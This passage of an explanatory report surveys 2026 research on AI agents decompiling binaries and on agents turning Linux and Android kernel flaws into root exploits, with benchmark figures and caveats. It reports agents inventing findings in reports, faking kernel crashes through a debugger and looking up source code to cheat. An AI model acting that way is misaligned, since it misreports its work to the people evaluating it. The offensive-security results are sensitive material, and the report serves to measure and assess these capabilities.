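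The result is good evidence that the best agents can match skilled people on small programs. However, both programs and their source code were public before some of the models' training ended. Ranking people by points per minute may also have excluded some who were slower but more thorough.

Many of the weaker models failed early. In 12 of the 17 runs that scored zero, the agent made at most two useful tool calls and then wrote a full report with invented findings. Others could understand code but struggled to find it. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 3.2 on the network program when it had to look up functions itself, and 6.8 when Doria and colleagues put all the decompiled code in its prompt.

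The three successful models moved through the programs quite differently from the people. The table below shows medians. A jump is a move between functions at different levels of the program when neither calls the other.

| | Network program: agents | Network program: people | File manager: agents | File manager: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that were jumps | 82% | 7% | 74% | 31% |
| Views of a function already seen | 8% | 86% | 6% | 77% |
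| Functions viewed at least once | 96% | 93% | 88% | 94% |

People followed the calls from one function to the next and kept returning to code they had already read. Agents jumped around the code and read nearly everything once. They had less need to reread it because it stayed in their context.

When the tool returned the original source code, with its names and types, the share of functions these models viewed fell from 89% to 65% on one program and from 73% to 33% on the other. Their scores didn't get worse. The strongest agents seem to use names when they have them, perhaps to decide what to skip, but can manage without them.

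An agent can read all of a program's code once only if the code fits in its context window. Doria and colleagues decompiled 4,000 real Windows and Linux binaries and found that the code of 1.9% of Linux system programs and up to 39.1% of Windows applications was too long for models that can take in at least a million tokens. The disassembly was about twice as long as the decompiled code. When a program doesn't fit, an agent has to choose what to read and keep notes on what it has learned. Agents can keep these notes in IDA Pro by renaming functions and adding comments, as the human analysts did, but the best-performing agents never did either.

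## Does recovered code behave like the original?

Code that a decompiler recovers can compile, pass its tests and still behave differently from the original. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (Liu, Raff and Micinski, 2026) tested 12,133 recovered functions on more inputs after they had passed every test supplied with them. About one in 20 behaved differently from the original. An analyst who only reads the code may never notice, but the difference matters to anyone who runs it to look for security flaws or wants to replace a program whose source is lost. Scores on SRE-Bench don't show whether recovered code behaves like the original, because agents could succeed there without recovering any source.

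### Four ways to score a recovered function

Suppose a program contains a function that halves a number:

```c
uint32_t half(uint32_t n) { return n / 2; }
```

The type `uint32_t` is an unsigned 32-bit number, which can't be negative and goes up to 4,294,967,295. Now suppose a decompiler recovers the function with the signed type `int32_t`, which uses half of the possible bit patterns for negative numbers:

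```c
int32_t half(int32_t n) { return n / 2; }
```

The two versions return the same result for every input up to 2,147,483,647 and different results for every larger input. For 3,000,000,000, the original returns 1,500,000,000, but the recovered version interprets the same 32 bits as −1,294,967,296 and returns −647,483,648.

The cheapest way to score the recovered function is to compare its text with the source. A common measure, edit similarity, counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other:

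$$\text{edit similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{changes}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

Deleting the letter *u* twice turns the original into the faulty version. The original is 43 characters long, so the similarity is 1 − 2/43, or 95%. A correct version can easily score lower. For example, `uint32_t f(uint32_t x) { return x >> 1; }` halves the number by shifting its bits one place to the right. It always gives the right answer but is only 81% similar.

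Researchers can also check whether the code compiles, which all of these versions do, or whether it passes tests. How much a pass shows depends on the inputs. Ten small numbers, the kind people tend to write, would always miss the fault in `half`, while ten inputs drawn at random from the whole range would miss it about once in 1,000 tries (0.5¹⁰).

The strictest standard is identical behaviour on every input. A computer can try all 4.3 billion inputs to `half` in a few seconds. If the function took two 32-bit numbers, checking all 2⁶⁴ pairs at a billion a second would take almost 600 years. Researchers therefore try more inputs or choose them better, accepting that this can prove a difference but not rule one out.

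### Two designs of language-model decompiler

With optimisation on, a compiler can reduce the original `half` to five bytes:

```
89 f8    mov  eax, edi
d1 e8    shr  eax, 1
c3       ret
```

The `shr` instruction shifts bits right and fills the empty places with 0s, which is correct only for unsigned numbers. The compiled code therefore still contains evidence of the right type, but a decompiler has to use it.

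Some language-model decompilers translate directly from assembly, so the model would get these three instructions and write C. Others refine the output of a conventional decompiler such as Ghidra, a free tool from the US National Security Agency. Ghidra might produce a function called `FUN_00101140` that returns `param_1 >> 1`, and the model would then choose better names and tidy the code. It helps the model that Ghidra has already inferred an unsigned type, but the model can replace that type with a wrong one.

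LLM4Decompile, published in 2024, came in both designs. Its developers took DeepSeek-Coder, an open model for writing code, and trained it further to reproduce original source. For an input *x* and source tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training minimised

$$L = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}, x).$$

The loss is small when the model gives each correct token a high probability. A wrong type raises it, but so does a harmless change of name, because the loss doesn't depend on what the code does when it runs. SK2Decompile, a later refinement system, also used reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues point out that its rewards depended on whether the code compiled and how well its identifiers matched, not on what the code did when run.

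To judge LLM4Decompile, its developers recompiled its output and ran tests on the result. This measure, called re-executability, is now one of the most common in the field. *SoK*, the 2026 review of source-code recovery, found it in 11 of 22 papers, alongside 52 other metrics.

Textual measures are still used, partly because they don't require running the code. Decompile-Bench, a 2025 data source for training and testing decompilers, pairs about two million compiled functions with their C or C++ source. Stanford AIMS's *Decompile-Bench* page offers 72,059 outputs from the conventional decompilers IDA and Ghidra, scored by edit similarity. The page warns that edit similarity doesn't measure correctness, and the faulty `half` would score very well despite its error.

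### What the usual tests miss

Liu and colleagues built Decompile-Diverge, a tool that doesn't depend on supplied tests. For each function, it writes a small program that calls the original, then generates inputs with a fuzzer, which changes inputs at random and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. The tool runs the recovered function on the same inputs and compares the return values, the data written to memory and the program's global variables.

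The tool exposed a fault in `decode6`, a function in ExeBench, a widely used collection of C functions with tests. The function converts a position number into grid coordinates. It divides the grid into bands six columns wide, with a narrower band at the end, but none of the function's ten supplied tests reaches the last band.

SK2Decompile's version passed all ten, although it stored the normal width and the width of the last band in the same variable. On a grid 16 columns wide, the last band is four columns wide and starts at column 12, after two bands of six. The recovered function had already changed its width variable to 4, so it calculated the starting column as 2 × 4 = 8 instead of 2 × 6 = 12. The function matched the original on 70 of 100 generated inputs.

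LLM4Decompile's version also passed the ten tests but matched on only 66 of the 100 inputs, because it replaced a division with a multiplication that overflows on very large numbers. Ghidra and Hex-Rays, the decompiler in IDA Pro, matched `decode6` on all 100 inputs. In another function, `image_fit`, LLM4Decompile gave unsigned dimensions too narrow a type, a mistake much like the one in `half`.

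Fuzzing also misses some differences. Of 15,379 recovered functions, 1.2% matched on all of the fuzzer's inputs but failed a supplied test, while 3.9% passed the supplied tests but differed on the fuzzer's inputs. The match rates in these results are therefore upper limits on how often the recovered code behaves like the original.

Because Decompile-Diverge generates its own inputs, Liu and colleagues could also use it on real code that came without tests. The table covers 291 functions from libraries on GitHub and 287 functions with publicly known security flaws. "Matched" means the decompiled code compiled and agreed with the original on every input.

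| System | Starts from | Library: compiled | Library: matched | Vulnerable: compiled | Vulnerable: matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | Binary | 75% | 74% | 30% | 27% |
| Hex-Rays | Binary | 81% | 78% | 23% | 19% |
| LLM4Decompile | Ghidra output | 90% | 62% | 64% | 38% |
| DeGPT-Qwen | Ghidra output | 74% | 69% | 30% | 27% |
| GLM-5.2 | Hex-Rays output | 80% | 71% | 31% | 25% |
| SK2Decompile | Hex-Rays output | 41% | 32% | 11% | 7% |
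| GLM-5.2 | Assembly | 41% | 28% | 23% | 8% |
| Nova | Assembly | 11% | 3% | 5% | 0% |

On the library functions, LLM4Decompile produced code that compiled more often than the Ghidra output it started from, but matched the original's behavior less often. Measuring only compilation would therefore rank the two in the wrong order. Nearly a third of LLM4Decompile's compiled functions behaved differently from the originals, compared with about one in 75 of Ghidra's.

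Ghidra and LLM4Decompile both matched the original on 137 functions, Ghidra alone on 77 and LLM4Decompile alone on 42. Choosing the better output each time would give 256 matches out of 291, or 88%. An analyst would struggle to make that choice, though, because Liu and colleagues build their test programs from the original source, which the analyst doesn't have.

Results on the vulnerable functions are more mixed. LLM4Decompile matched more of them than Ghidra did, because Ghidra's output seldom compiled. But 25 of the 183 LLM4Decompile functions that compiled no longer crashed on an input that crashes the original, so anyone testing them for the flaw would wrongly conclude that it wasn't there. This never happened with Ghidra's output.

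Liu and colleagues trace many of the differences to invented details. When Ghidra or Hex-Rays can't recover a detail, it leaves a visible gap, such as a placeholder type or an expression that means "the four bytes stored 40 bytes after this address". A refining model tends to replace the gap with a plausible field and type. The user will notice a wrong guess if it stops the code from compiling, but may miss it otherwise.

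For the library functions, 53% of compiled outputs with an invented field, type or function call differed from the original, compared with 20% of those without one. The inventions may not have caused the differences, since harder functions may lead to both invention and error, but the gap persisted among functions of similar length. DeGPT-Qwen, which makes small edits to Ghidra's text, produced few inventions, and its results were close to Ghidra's.

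These figures are weak evidence of how well the best agents of late 2026 would perform. LLM4Decompile is two years old, and most of the systems tested write their answer without compiling or running it. The figures also don't cover the strongest agents in the SRE-Bench tests.

### Does feedback help?

*SoK* tested eight configurations of published methods on 500 ExeBench functions. The researchers compiled each function for nine kinds of processor at five levels of optimisation, with and without symbols, producing 45,000 binaries. They counted code as compiled only if the test program could also call it, which requires the right number and types of arguments. The table gives averages over all the binaries.

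| Method | Starts from | Compiled and callable | Passed tests | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Decompile | Ghidra output | 64% | 58% | 0.25 |
| FidelityGPT | Ghidra output | 47% | 35% | 0.39 |
| SK2Decompile | Ghidra output | 53% | 33% | 0.42 |
| LLM4Decompile | Ghidra output | 42% | 26% | 0.40 |
| DeGPT | Ghidra output | 30% | 25% | 0.34 |
| SCCDEC | Assembly | 18% | 7% | 0.24 |
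| LLM4Decompile | Assembly | 14% | 5% | 0.23 |
| Nova | Assembly | 9% | 3% | 0.18 |

Agent4Decompile passed the most tests but came fifth in edit similarity. It was the only method that repeatedly repaired its code using feedback from compiling and running it, which helped the code work but made it look less like the source. In a smaller experiment that tested compiler feedback alone, showing Google's Gemma 4 31B its compiler errors once raised the share of C functions it recovered correctly from 47% to 59%.

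*SoK* also used a check that doesn't run the code. It recompiles the recovered function with the original compiler and settings, then compares the machine code byte by byte. The signed `half` would fail this check, but the version with `x >> 1` would pass because an optimising compiler turns it into the same instructions as `n / 2`. A match is very strong evidence of identical behaviour, but many correct functions fail because they compile to different instructions. Agent4Decompile, the best method on this measure, matched only 22% of the time.

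The choice of functions can also change the ranking. SK2Decompile beat LLM4Decompile on ExeBench functions, but it matched only about half as many of Liu and colleagues' library functions as LLM4Decompile did. ExeBench functions mostly use simple types, while real libraries define their own. SK2Decompile often invented fields for these custom types, and more than half of its output didn't compile.

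Gemma had to recover C++, Go, Rust and Fortran functions in their original languages. After one round of compiler feedback, at least 94% of its output in each language compiled, but only 1% to 16% passed the tests. In most of the C++ and Rust cases, the test program couldn't call the function because its arguments or return type were wrong.

Feedback can also push an agent towards the wrong goal. In *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics*, Archibald and Thijssen (2026) rewarded agents for code that recompiled to the same structure of blocks and jumps as the original binary. Similarity rose from 0.5–0.7 to at least 0.85 within a few rounds, but the code became harder to read because agents found it easiest to keep the decompiler's names and odd constructions. A similar structure also doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. Both versions of `half` consist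 of a single block with no jumps, yet they behave differently.

### Assembly or decompiled code?

In *SoK*, methods that started from Ghidra's output did far better than those that started from assembly. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the assembly models were trained on one processor family and tested on nine. *Does Representation Matter?*, by Pelayo-Benedet, Borgolte and Rodríguez, compared the inputs more directly. It gave five general-purpose models the same 306 unoptimised ExeBench functions in four forms: plain disassembly and the Binary Ninja decompiler's three intermediate languages, which are progressively closer to source code. Each model tried every function ten times in each form.

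The benefit depended on the model. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, recovered 13.7% of functions correctly from disassembly and 32.8% from the highest-level form. Anthropic's larger Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 74.8% to 67.4%. (The paper's text attributes the Sonnet 4 figures to GPT-4.1, but the percentages in its chart add up only if they belong to Sonnet 4.) The models date from 2024 and 2025, but the pattern is consistent with the results on the hacking puzzles that Claude Code solved at least as well without a decompiler as with one.

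Recovered functions usually passed all their tests or none, with only 3% to 9% passing some but not others. That may partly reflect the tests, since ExeBench has just ten per function and the signed `half` could count as completely correct. GPT-4.1's success rate fell from about 86% on the simplest functions to 11% on the most complex, with complexity measured by the number and variety of operators and values in the code.

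### ProgramBench: rebuilding without reading

In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), agents get a compiled program and its documentation, and must write a complete program that behaves the same. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. Agents can run the original as often as they like, but file permissions stop them from reading its machine code, so they cannot decompile it. They have no internet access.

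This makes the benchmark a test of reimplementation more than recovery. An agent given `half` would try some numbers, guess the rule and write it in any language, without seeing `shr` or having to infer a type from it. In practice, agents aren't reconstructing the lost source. Half of their solutions used a different language from the original, and those that passed at least 75% of the tests had a median length of 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals.

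Agents may also benefit from having seen the programs in training, since many are famous and their source is public. Yang and colleagues tried to limit this by making agents write in a different programming language from the original. Scores fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but rose slightly for three GPT models, so the role of memory is unclear. When agents had internet access, a panel of AI judges flagged three of the four models tested for cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly by looking up the source. The judges often disagreed, so the true rate is uncertain.

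An agent wrote the hidden tests by exploring each program and its source. The median task has 770 tests, and a solution must pass all of them to count as resolved. None of the nine models in the paper resolved a task, and the best, Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of tasks. In an unofficial copy of the leaderboard from 11 May, ProgramBench (2026), GPT-5.5 at a very high effort setting ranks first. It resolved one of the 200 tasks (0.5%) and passed at least 95% of the tests on 13.5% of them. These models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, so the scores probably understate what agents could do by late 2026.

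A solution that passes 95% of 770 tests still fails 38. Those failures might all come from one small mistake or from a whole missing feature, so Yang and colleagues warn against reading the percentage as the share of the program that works. Agents chose to submit in 98% of runs, so the limits on time and steps don't explain the failures. The agents could have kept comparing their program with the original on new inputs, but they stopped while differences remained.

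### Reading and editing raw bytes

Xenos and Giannopoulos removed a different set of tools in *Programming in the Machine Code Space* (2026). Their model could read a program's bytes but couldn't run anything. According to the Italian technology site ilsoftware.it, they converted each file to a text list of hexadecimal bytes and gave it to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The model had no disassembler and only one attempt.

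For `half`, the list would be `89 f8 d1 e8 c3`. Changing `e8` to `f8` turns `shr` into `sar`, which shifts signed numbers. With that one wrong byte, the function would return −647,483,648 for 3,000,000,000, the same fault as in the signed version.

The model worked out the options of `ministat`, a small statistics program from FreeBSD, and found an anomaly that is now in FreeBSD's bug tracker. The program's source is public, so the model may have known some of this already. The model also added features to a word counter, an encryption tool and a simple ledger without making the files larger. All three edited programs passed the researchers' tests. Editing a binary in place preserves every instruction the model doesn't change, which is an advantage over decompiling and recompiling it. But three programs are a very small sample, and their tests could miss side effects, as the tests for `decode6`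 did.

No file in the study was larger than 70 kilobytes. The researchers estimate that 10 megabytes of code would take about 24 million tokens, or roughly 2.4 tokens per byte. At that rate, a 70-kilobyte file takes about 170,000 tokens, and a model with a million-token limit could take in about 400 kilobytes.

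## Can agents turn kernel bugs into working attacks?

Agents can turn some published kernel bugs into working attacks without human help, even when the system's normal defences are on. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 152 Linux flaws that seemed to affect Android phones. It triggered 38 of them from an ordinary app and turned 17 into attacks that gave the app full control of the system. Earlier models did much worse, and most of their successful attacks stopped working when researchers switched the defences back on.

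### Four separate abilities

The driver for the cinema's ticket printer releases the memory holding the ticket queue too early. To exploit this flaw, an attacker first has to find it, by reading the code or by running the driver until something goes wrong. The attacker then has to trigger it with a program that makes the kernel use the released memory, which usually crashes the kernel.

A crash alone gives an attacker very little. To exploit the bug, the attacker has to turn it into something useful, such as root access, which is full control of the machine. On a real machine, the exploit also has to get past standard defences, called mitigations. One of them loads the kernel at a new random address on every boot, so the attacker can't know in advance where anything is in memory.

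Most tests cover only one or two of these steps and give the agent the rest. Repair benchmarks such as Live-kBench supply a working trigger, and the agent only has to write a patch.

### Finding new bugs

In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) report finding about 200 different crashes in the Linux kernel using Claude Opus 4.6 and a kernel fuzzer. More than 20 of the bugs have CVE numbers, the identifiers in a public catalogue of security flaws, and the team is still reporting the rest to developers.

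One of these bugs was in the code that lets several network connections work as one. It appeared only if one thread changed the list of connections while another was sending data, and four years of fuzzing and code review had missed it. Fuzzers tend to spend less time on code once it stops producing anything new, and here nothing new happened until the two operations overlapped. An agent can read the code, pick out functions that might interfere with each other and direct the fuzzer to spend more time on them. After the bug caused a crash, the agent needed several hours and many failed attempts, but no human help, to work out the cause and write a program that confirmed it.

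We can't tell how many of the 200 crashes the agent added, because there is no run of the same fuzzer without the agent for comparison. Many of the crashes may be useless to an attacker. When Shehada and Qian had a model review 1,233 catalogued flaws in kernel code that Android apps might reach, it ruled out half as unable to corrupt memory or reveal data.

### Triggering known flaws

In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested only whether an agent could trigger a flaw. They gave their agent system, K-REPRO, 100 flaws from kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers for working attacks on Linux. For each flaw, the agent received the developers' patch, the source code and a virtual machine running the kernel from just before the patch. It had to write a program that crashed this kernel. The patch shows roughly where the flaw is, so the agent didn't have to find it.

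With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, K-REPRO triggered 56 of the 100 flaws in one run, taking an average of 19 minutes and $4 per flaw. A second run triggered 52, but the two runs had only 45 flaws in common. Further attempts at the remaining failures brought the total to 64, where it stopped rising.

Memorization probably doesn't explain much of the agent's success. It triggered 34 of the 58 flaws that developers had patched before the model's training cutoff (59%) and 22 of the 42 patched later (52%), a difference that could easily be chance. In four cases, an agent cheated by using the debugger to tamper with the running kernel and fake a crash. The researchers counted these as failures.

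The agent had the most trouble with race conditions, which are bugs that depend on the order of events. It triggered 7 of the 24 flaws that involved a race and 49 of the 76 that didn't. Among flaws without a race, it did worse when the kernel mishandles memory it has released, as in the printer driver (36 of 60), than when the kernel reads or writes past the end of a piece of memory (13 of 15).

Pu and colleagues also examined 13 flaws that the agent never triggered under any conditions. It had misunderstood the cause of eight. For example, one patch mentioned only one kind of object, so the agent kept trying to corrupt that object, but the flaw actually corrupted a related one that the patch didn't name. Three failures came from the test setup, such as a missing kernel option, and in the other two the agent couldn't hit the brief moment when the race condition occurs.

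Removing the debugger reduced the agent's successes by only one, while removing the developers' message explaining their patch reduced them from 56 to 39. An agent that misunderstood a bug rarely corrected its mistake by watching the kernel more closely.

K-REPRO still did better than the best conventional tool, a fuzzer called SyzDirect that concentrates on the patched code. On an older set of 100 bugs, SyzDirect triggered 42 with ten runs per bug, taking almost 12 hours on average when it succeeded. The researchers could rebuild 85 of these bugs, and K-REPRO triggered 57 of them in an average of 17 minutes. Even if the other 15 are counted as failures, K-REPRO triggered more bugs. But the bugs came from syzbot, so the model may have seen some of the answers.

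### From a crash to control

In the tests described in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, the agent has to produce one exact effect inside the kernel, not just crash it, such as reading a secret number that the verifier has placed in the kernel's memory or overwriting another. The numbers change on every boot, so an agent can't reuse an old answer.

In the 25 Linux tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 caused a kernel fault in 21 and achieved the required effect in 14. GPT-5.4 caused a fault in 17 but achieved the effect in only five. Counting only faults would therefore make GPT-5.4 look almost as capable as Opus 4.6. Given a working trigger, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 23 tasks and GPT-5.4 in 12. Even these successes fall short of a full attack, because an attacker would normally have to combine several such effects to gain control.

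### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) tests agents on complete attacks. The benchmark has 898 instances based on real flaws that developers have since fixed. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser) and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch.

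To prove that it has succeeded, the agent must submit a flag, a new secret string that the test generates and stores where the agent has no permission to read it. In a kernel task, the agent starts with few privileges inside a virtual machine, and the flag is on a disk that it can open only by exploiting the kernel to get around those restrictions.

An agent might get the flag by using a different flaw from the one it was given, so two AI judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, read the record of each successful attempt and decide whether the attack used the assigned flaw. People settle disagreements between the judges. On 58 attempts that experts had already labelled, GPT-5.5's verdicts matched the experts' labels every time and Opus 4.6's matched 56 times. In both of its errors, Opus 4.6 accepted an attack that had used another flaw.

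In the main test, agents had two hours per instance. The targets' defences were off, and the AI companies' safety filters were also off under programmes for approved security researchers. Wang and colleagues then restored the defences and reran each model on the instances it had solved.

| Model | Flags | Solved with the assigned flaw | Of these, kernel | Solved again with defences on | Of these, kernel |
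|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 12 | 45 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 22 | 21 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Epoch AI calls Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. The totals fit that claim, but the kernel results don't. GPT-5.5 solved almost twice as many kernel instances as Mythos Preview, though the gap of 10 instances out of 193 could be partly luck.

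The two models also ran under slightly different conditions. Anthropic ran the Mythos trials itself, and only a Claude model judged them. That judge's two known mistakes were of a kind that raises scores, so Mythos's score may be slightly too high. Wang and colleagues report that Mythos also had an extra file of instructions, but *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own account, says that all models had identical prompts.

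### Is kernel success a stronger signal?

Wang and colleagues regard success on the kernel as an especially important sign of advanced ability, for four reasons. All running programs share the kernel's memory, so an attacker can hardly predict how it will be arranged. Many kernel flaws depend on timing that the attacker doesn't fully control. A small change in version or configuration can require a different attack. Finally, a crash leaves little information about what went wrong.

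The scores partly support them. GPT-5.4 solved 53 instances outside the kernel but only one inside it, and the four weaker models each solved at most one kernel instance. A model that solves a dozen kernel instances can evidently do something these models can't.

GPT-5.5 succeeded only slightly less often in the kernel than elsewhere, solving 11% of the kernel instances, 14% of those in ordinary programs and 15% of those in V8. Mythos had a larger drop, from 21% in both ordinary programs and V8 to 6% in the kernel. But the three groups may not contain the same share of exploitable flaws. Some of the kernel instances come from kernelCTF, where someone had already built a working attack, while many flaws in ordinary programs come from fuzzers and may be harmless. The kernel could therefore be harder than GPT-5.5's percentages suggest.

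### What complicates the totals

GPT-5.5 captured 90 flags and Mythos captured 69 that didn't count because the agent had used a flaw other than the assigned one. Usually the agent had found an easier flaw close to the assigned one. Occasionally it concluded that the assigned flaw was useless and searched for new ones, in a few cases with a fuzzer. Excluding these flags makes sense for measuring how dangerous a particular flaw is. But an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, so the totals that include them, 210 for GPT-5.5 and 226 for Mythos, are more relevant for judging the threat from attackers.

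The two-hour limit reduced the number of instances Mythos solved. When Wang and colleagues gave it six hours, it kept solving new ones with no clear sign of levelling off. Opus 4.6, by contrast, solved about 15 within half an hour and made almost no progress after that.

Each model also had only one attempt per instance. Mythos and GPT-5.5 together solved 186 instances, including 91 that both solved, and the other five models added four more. With the six-hour runs, the total reaches 239. Someone who could use several models and try repeatedly would do considerably better than the individual totals of 157 and 120 suggest.

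Some models refused the task or gave up on it. GPT-5.4 refused 36 times and GLM-5.1 23 times, even with the filters switched off, because companies also train models to decline such requests. Opus 4.7 solved fewer than half as many instances as the older Opus 4.6, often because it concluded early that a flaw couldn't be exploited.

Opus 4.7 may sometimes have been right that a flaw could not be exploited, since nobody knows how many of the benchmark's 898 flaws can be. Mythos exploited 157, which is 17% of the benchmark but an unknown, larger share of the exploitable flaws. A flaw's first symptoms are a poor guide to whether it can be exploited. In one V8 task, GPT-5.4 started with an input that produced only a harmless error in the normal build, and it still managed to run its own code.

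### Defences and safety filters

When Wang and colleagues restored the defences, Mythos still succeeded in 45 of the 157 cases where it had succeeded without them, and GPT-5.5 in 21 of 120. In the kernel, Mythos still succeeded in 3 of 12 cases and GPT-5.5 in 8 of 22.

Some of that loss would have occurred anyway, since agents don't repeat every success. K-REPRO lost 11 of its 56 successes, about 20%, when Pu and colleagues reran it unchanged. The kernel losses in ExploitGym were 75% for Mythos and 64% for GPT-5.5, so the defences probably account for most of them. But ExploitGym didn't retry instances that a model had failed, so it could have missed a few successes.

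The two kernel defences in ExploitGym also work differently. Random addresses make an attack harder, but a capable agent may find a way around them. The other defence stops ordinary users from creating user namespaces, which give them access to more of the kernel's code. If the faulty code can't be reached without user namespaces, the attack becomes impossible. So when an agent succeeds without the defences but fails with them, it may have lacked the skill, or the attack may no longer have been possible.

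With OpenAI's default safety filters on, GPT-5.5 solved nothing. In 88% of runs, the filters stopped the agent before it used any tools. In the rest, it made an average of 4.4 requests and never got past initial exploration. GPT-5.5's 120 successes therefore show what the model could do for an approved researcher in May 2026, not what it would do for an ordinary customer. The researchers didn't hide the purpose of the task, so the test doesn't show how well the filters would work against someone who did.

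### How much human help?

Bajaj and colleagues turned their network bug into a complete attack, which won a $10,000 bounty from kernelCTF. They had to help the agent a good deal, giving it a collection of public and private techniques and guiding it through the harder steps. One of the kernel's defences kept stopping the attack almost immediately. The agent spent two days trying and failing to get past it, and a human expert found the way. The agent also tried known techniques that couldn't work with this bug, and changed its approach only after the researchers explained the problem. It then finished the attack on a modern Linux system with several defences turned on.

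The team concludes that exploiting complex flaws in a well-defended kernel still requires human expertise at critical steps. But that conclusion is based on one bug and one model, Opus 4.6, which solved a single kernel instance in ExploitGym. Later results with GPT-5.6 Sol show that some flaws no longer require human expertise to exploit.

### Newer models

GPT-6 Astra's clearest published exploit score is for browser flaws. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, another 2026 benchmark, when OpenAI tested it without its production safeguards. ExploitBench consists of 41 known V8 flaws. Cheng and colleagues reported in May that Mythos Preview had gained full control of V8 with 21 of them. Astra had five attempts at each flaw, and OpenAI warns that earlier exposure to these old flaws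 may have inflated Astra's score.

Shehada and Qian's Android test is better evidence about the kernel. They started with 10,301 Linux flaws catalogued between January 2024 and September 2026 and narrowed them to 152 that appeared to affect a particular Android kernel. For each flaw, GPT-5.6 Sol received the public patch and the source code, but no code to trigger it and no general internet access. It first had to trigger the flaw from an ordinary app on a virtual phone, then build an app that gained root access, disabled Android's main access controls and read a secret file. A verifier ran the finished app on a fresh virtual phone that had the normal defences on and that the agent couldn't reach. Seventeen apps succeeded, and a separate AI reviewer confirmed that each used its assigned flaw.

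Sol failed to trigger 114 flaws, most of which probably no attacker could have triggered from an ordinary app. The app lacked the necessary permissions in over 60% of these cases, and the phone's kernel didn't include the relevant feature in about 20%.

A successful attack took a median of 14 hours and $321 in model fees. Counting the screening and all the failures, the whole project cost $28,770, or about $1,700 per working attack. The researchers had set a limit of $1,250 per flaw, and 16 of the 21 failed exploit attempts ended because they reached it, so a larger budget might have produced more than 17 working attacks. In most of those 16, Sol had built parts of an attack but still relied on debugging tools that the finished app couldn't use. In the other five, Sol concluded that no attack was possible.

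Sol triggered 38 flaws, 10 of which already had published attacks. It exploited seven of those and 10 of the other 28. It may have done better on the first group because those flaws were easier, or because it remembered something about them. Its 10 attacks on the second group are stronger evidence of ability because it had no published attacks to copy.

Sol turned 17 of 38 flaws into working attacks, while GPT-5.5 managed eight of 193 with defences on. The gap is partly due to Sol being the newer model, but the tests also differed. GPT-5.5 had two hours per instance and used about $35 of computing on average. Sol worked only on flaws it had already triggered, which removed many of the hopeless cases.

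An attack that works once may fail the next time, especially if it depends on a race condition. Shehada and Qian ran each of the 17 attacks on ten freshly started virtual phones. Fifteen worked at least eight times out of ten, in some cases after Sol had spent more time improving them. Of the other two, one worked three times and the other worked once.

Sol then adapted nine of the attacks to real Google Pixel phones running older, unpatched software. It succeeded in 12 of 14 trials. Both failures involved the same flaw and happened because the real phone's timing differed from the virtual one's.

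## What can make a score misleading?

Anthropic, Terminal-Bench and Artificial Analysis have each published scores for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, and the gap between the two models differs among the three sets of scores.

| Who published the scores | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 66.4% | 57.9% | 8.5 |
| Terminal-Bench leaderboard | 64.8% | 58.2% | 6.6 |
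| Artificial Analysis | 59.6% | 59.6% | 0 |

Anthropic published its figures when it launched the model in September, and its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the model "the new leading model". Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model* reports the figures and describes the gap as "8.5% higher efficiency", although the score measures only how often an agent succeeds. Journal du Net's *Code, bureautique, recherche* reports the tie. Chance, the computer an agent runs on, the harness, cheating or a faulty verifier can each produce differences of this size.

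### Chance

Suppose an agent tries each of the 66 tasks once and solves 60% of them. If the tasks were a random sample of the work they stand for, the standard error of the score would be

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{66}} \approx 0.06.$$

The 95% margin is about twice that, or 12 points, so the agent's success rate on such work in general could be anywhere from 48% to 72%. The error in the gap between two scores is larger, because both scores contribute to it. If Opus 5.5 and Astra had each made one attempt at 66 separate tasks, the margin on Anthropic's 8.5-point gap would be about 16 points.

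But both models attempted the same tasks, which makes the comparison more precise. A task that both solve, or both fail, doesn't affect the gap. Suppose Opus 5.5 solved 44 tasks and Astra 38, which is close to Anthropic's percentages. If Opus alone solved eight tasks and Astra alone solved two, the margin on the gap would shrink to about 9 points, roughly the size of the gap itself. With less overlap, such as 14 tasks solved only by Opus and eight only by Astra, the margin would be about 14 points. Judging the gap therefore requires the results for each task, not just the two percentages.

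Repeated attempts help less than one might expect. Five attempts at each task give 330 results, and if all 330 were independent, the margin on a 60% score would fall from 12 points to about 5. Attempts at the same task tend to go the same way, though, as GPT-5's did on METR's tasks. For *n* tasks and *k* attempts at each,

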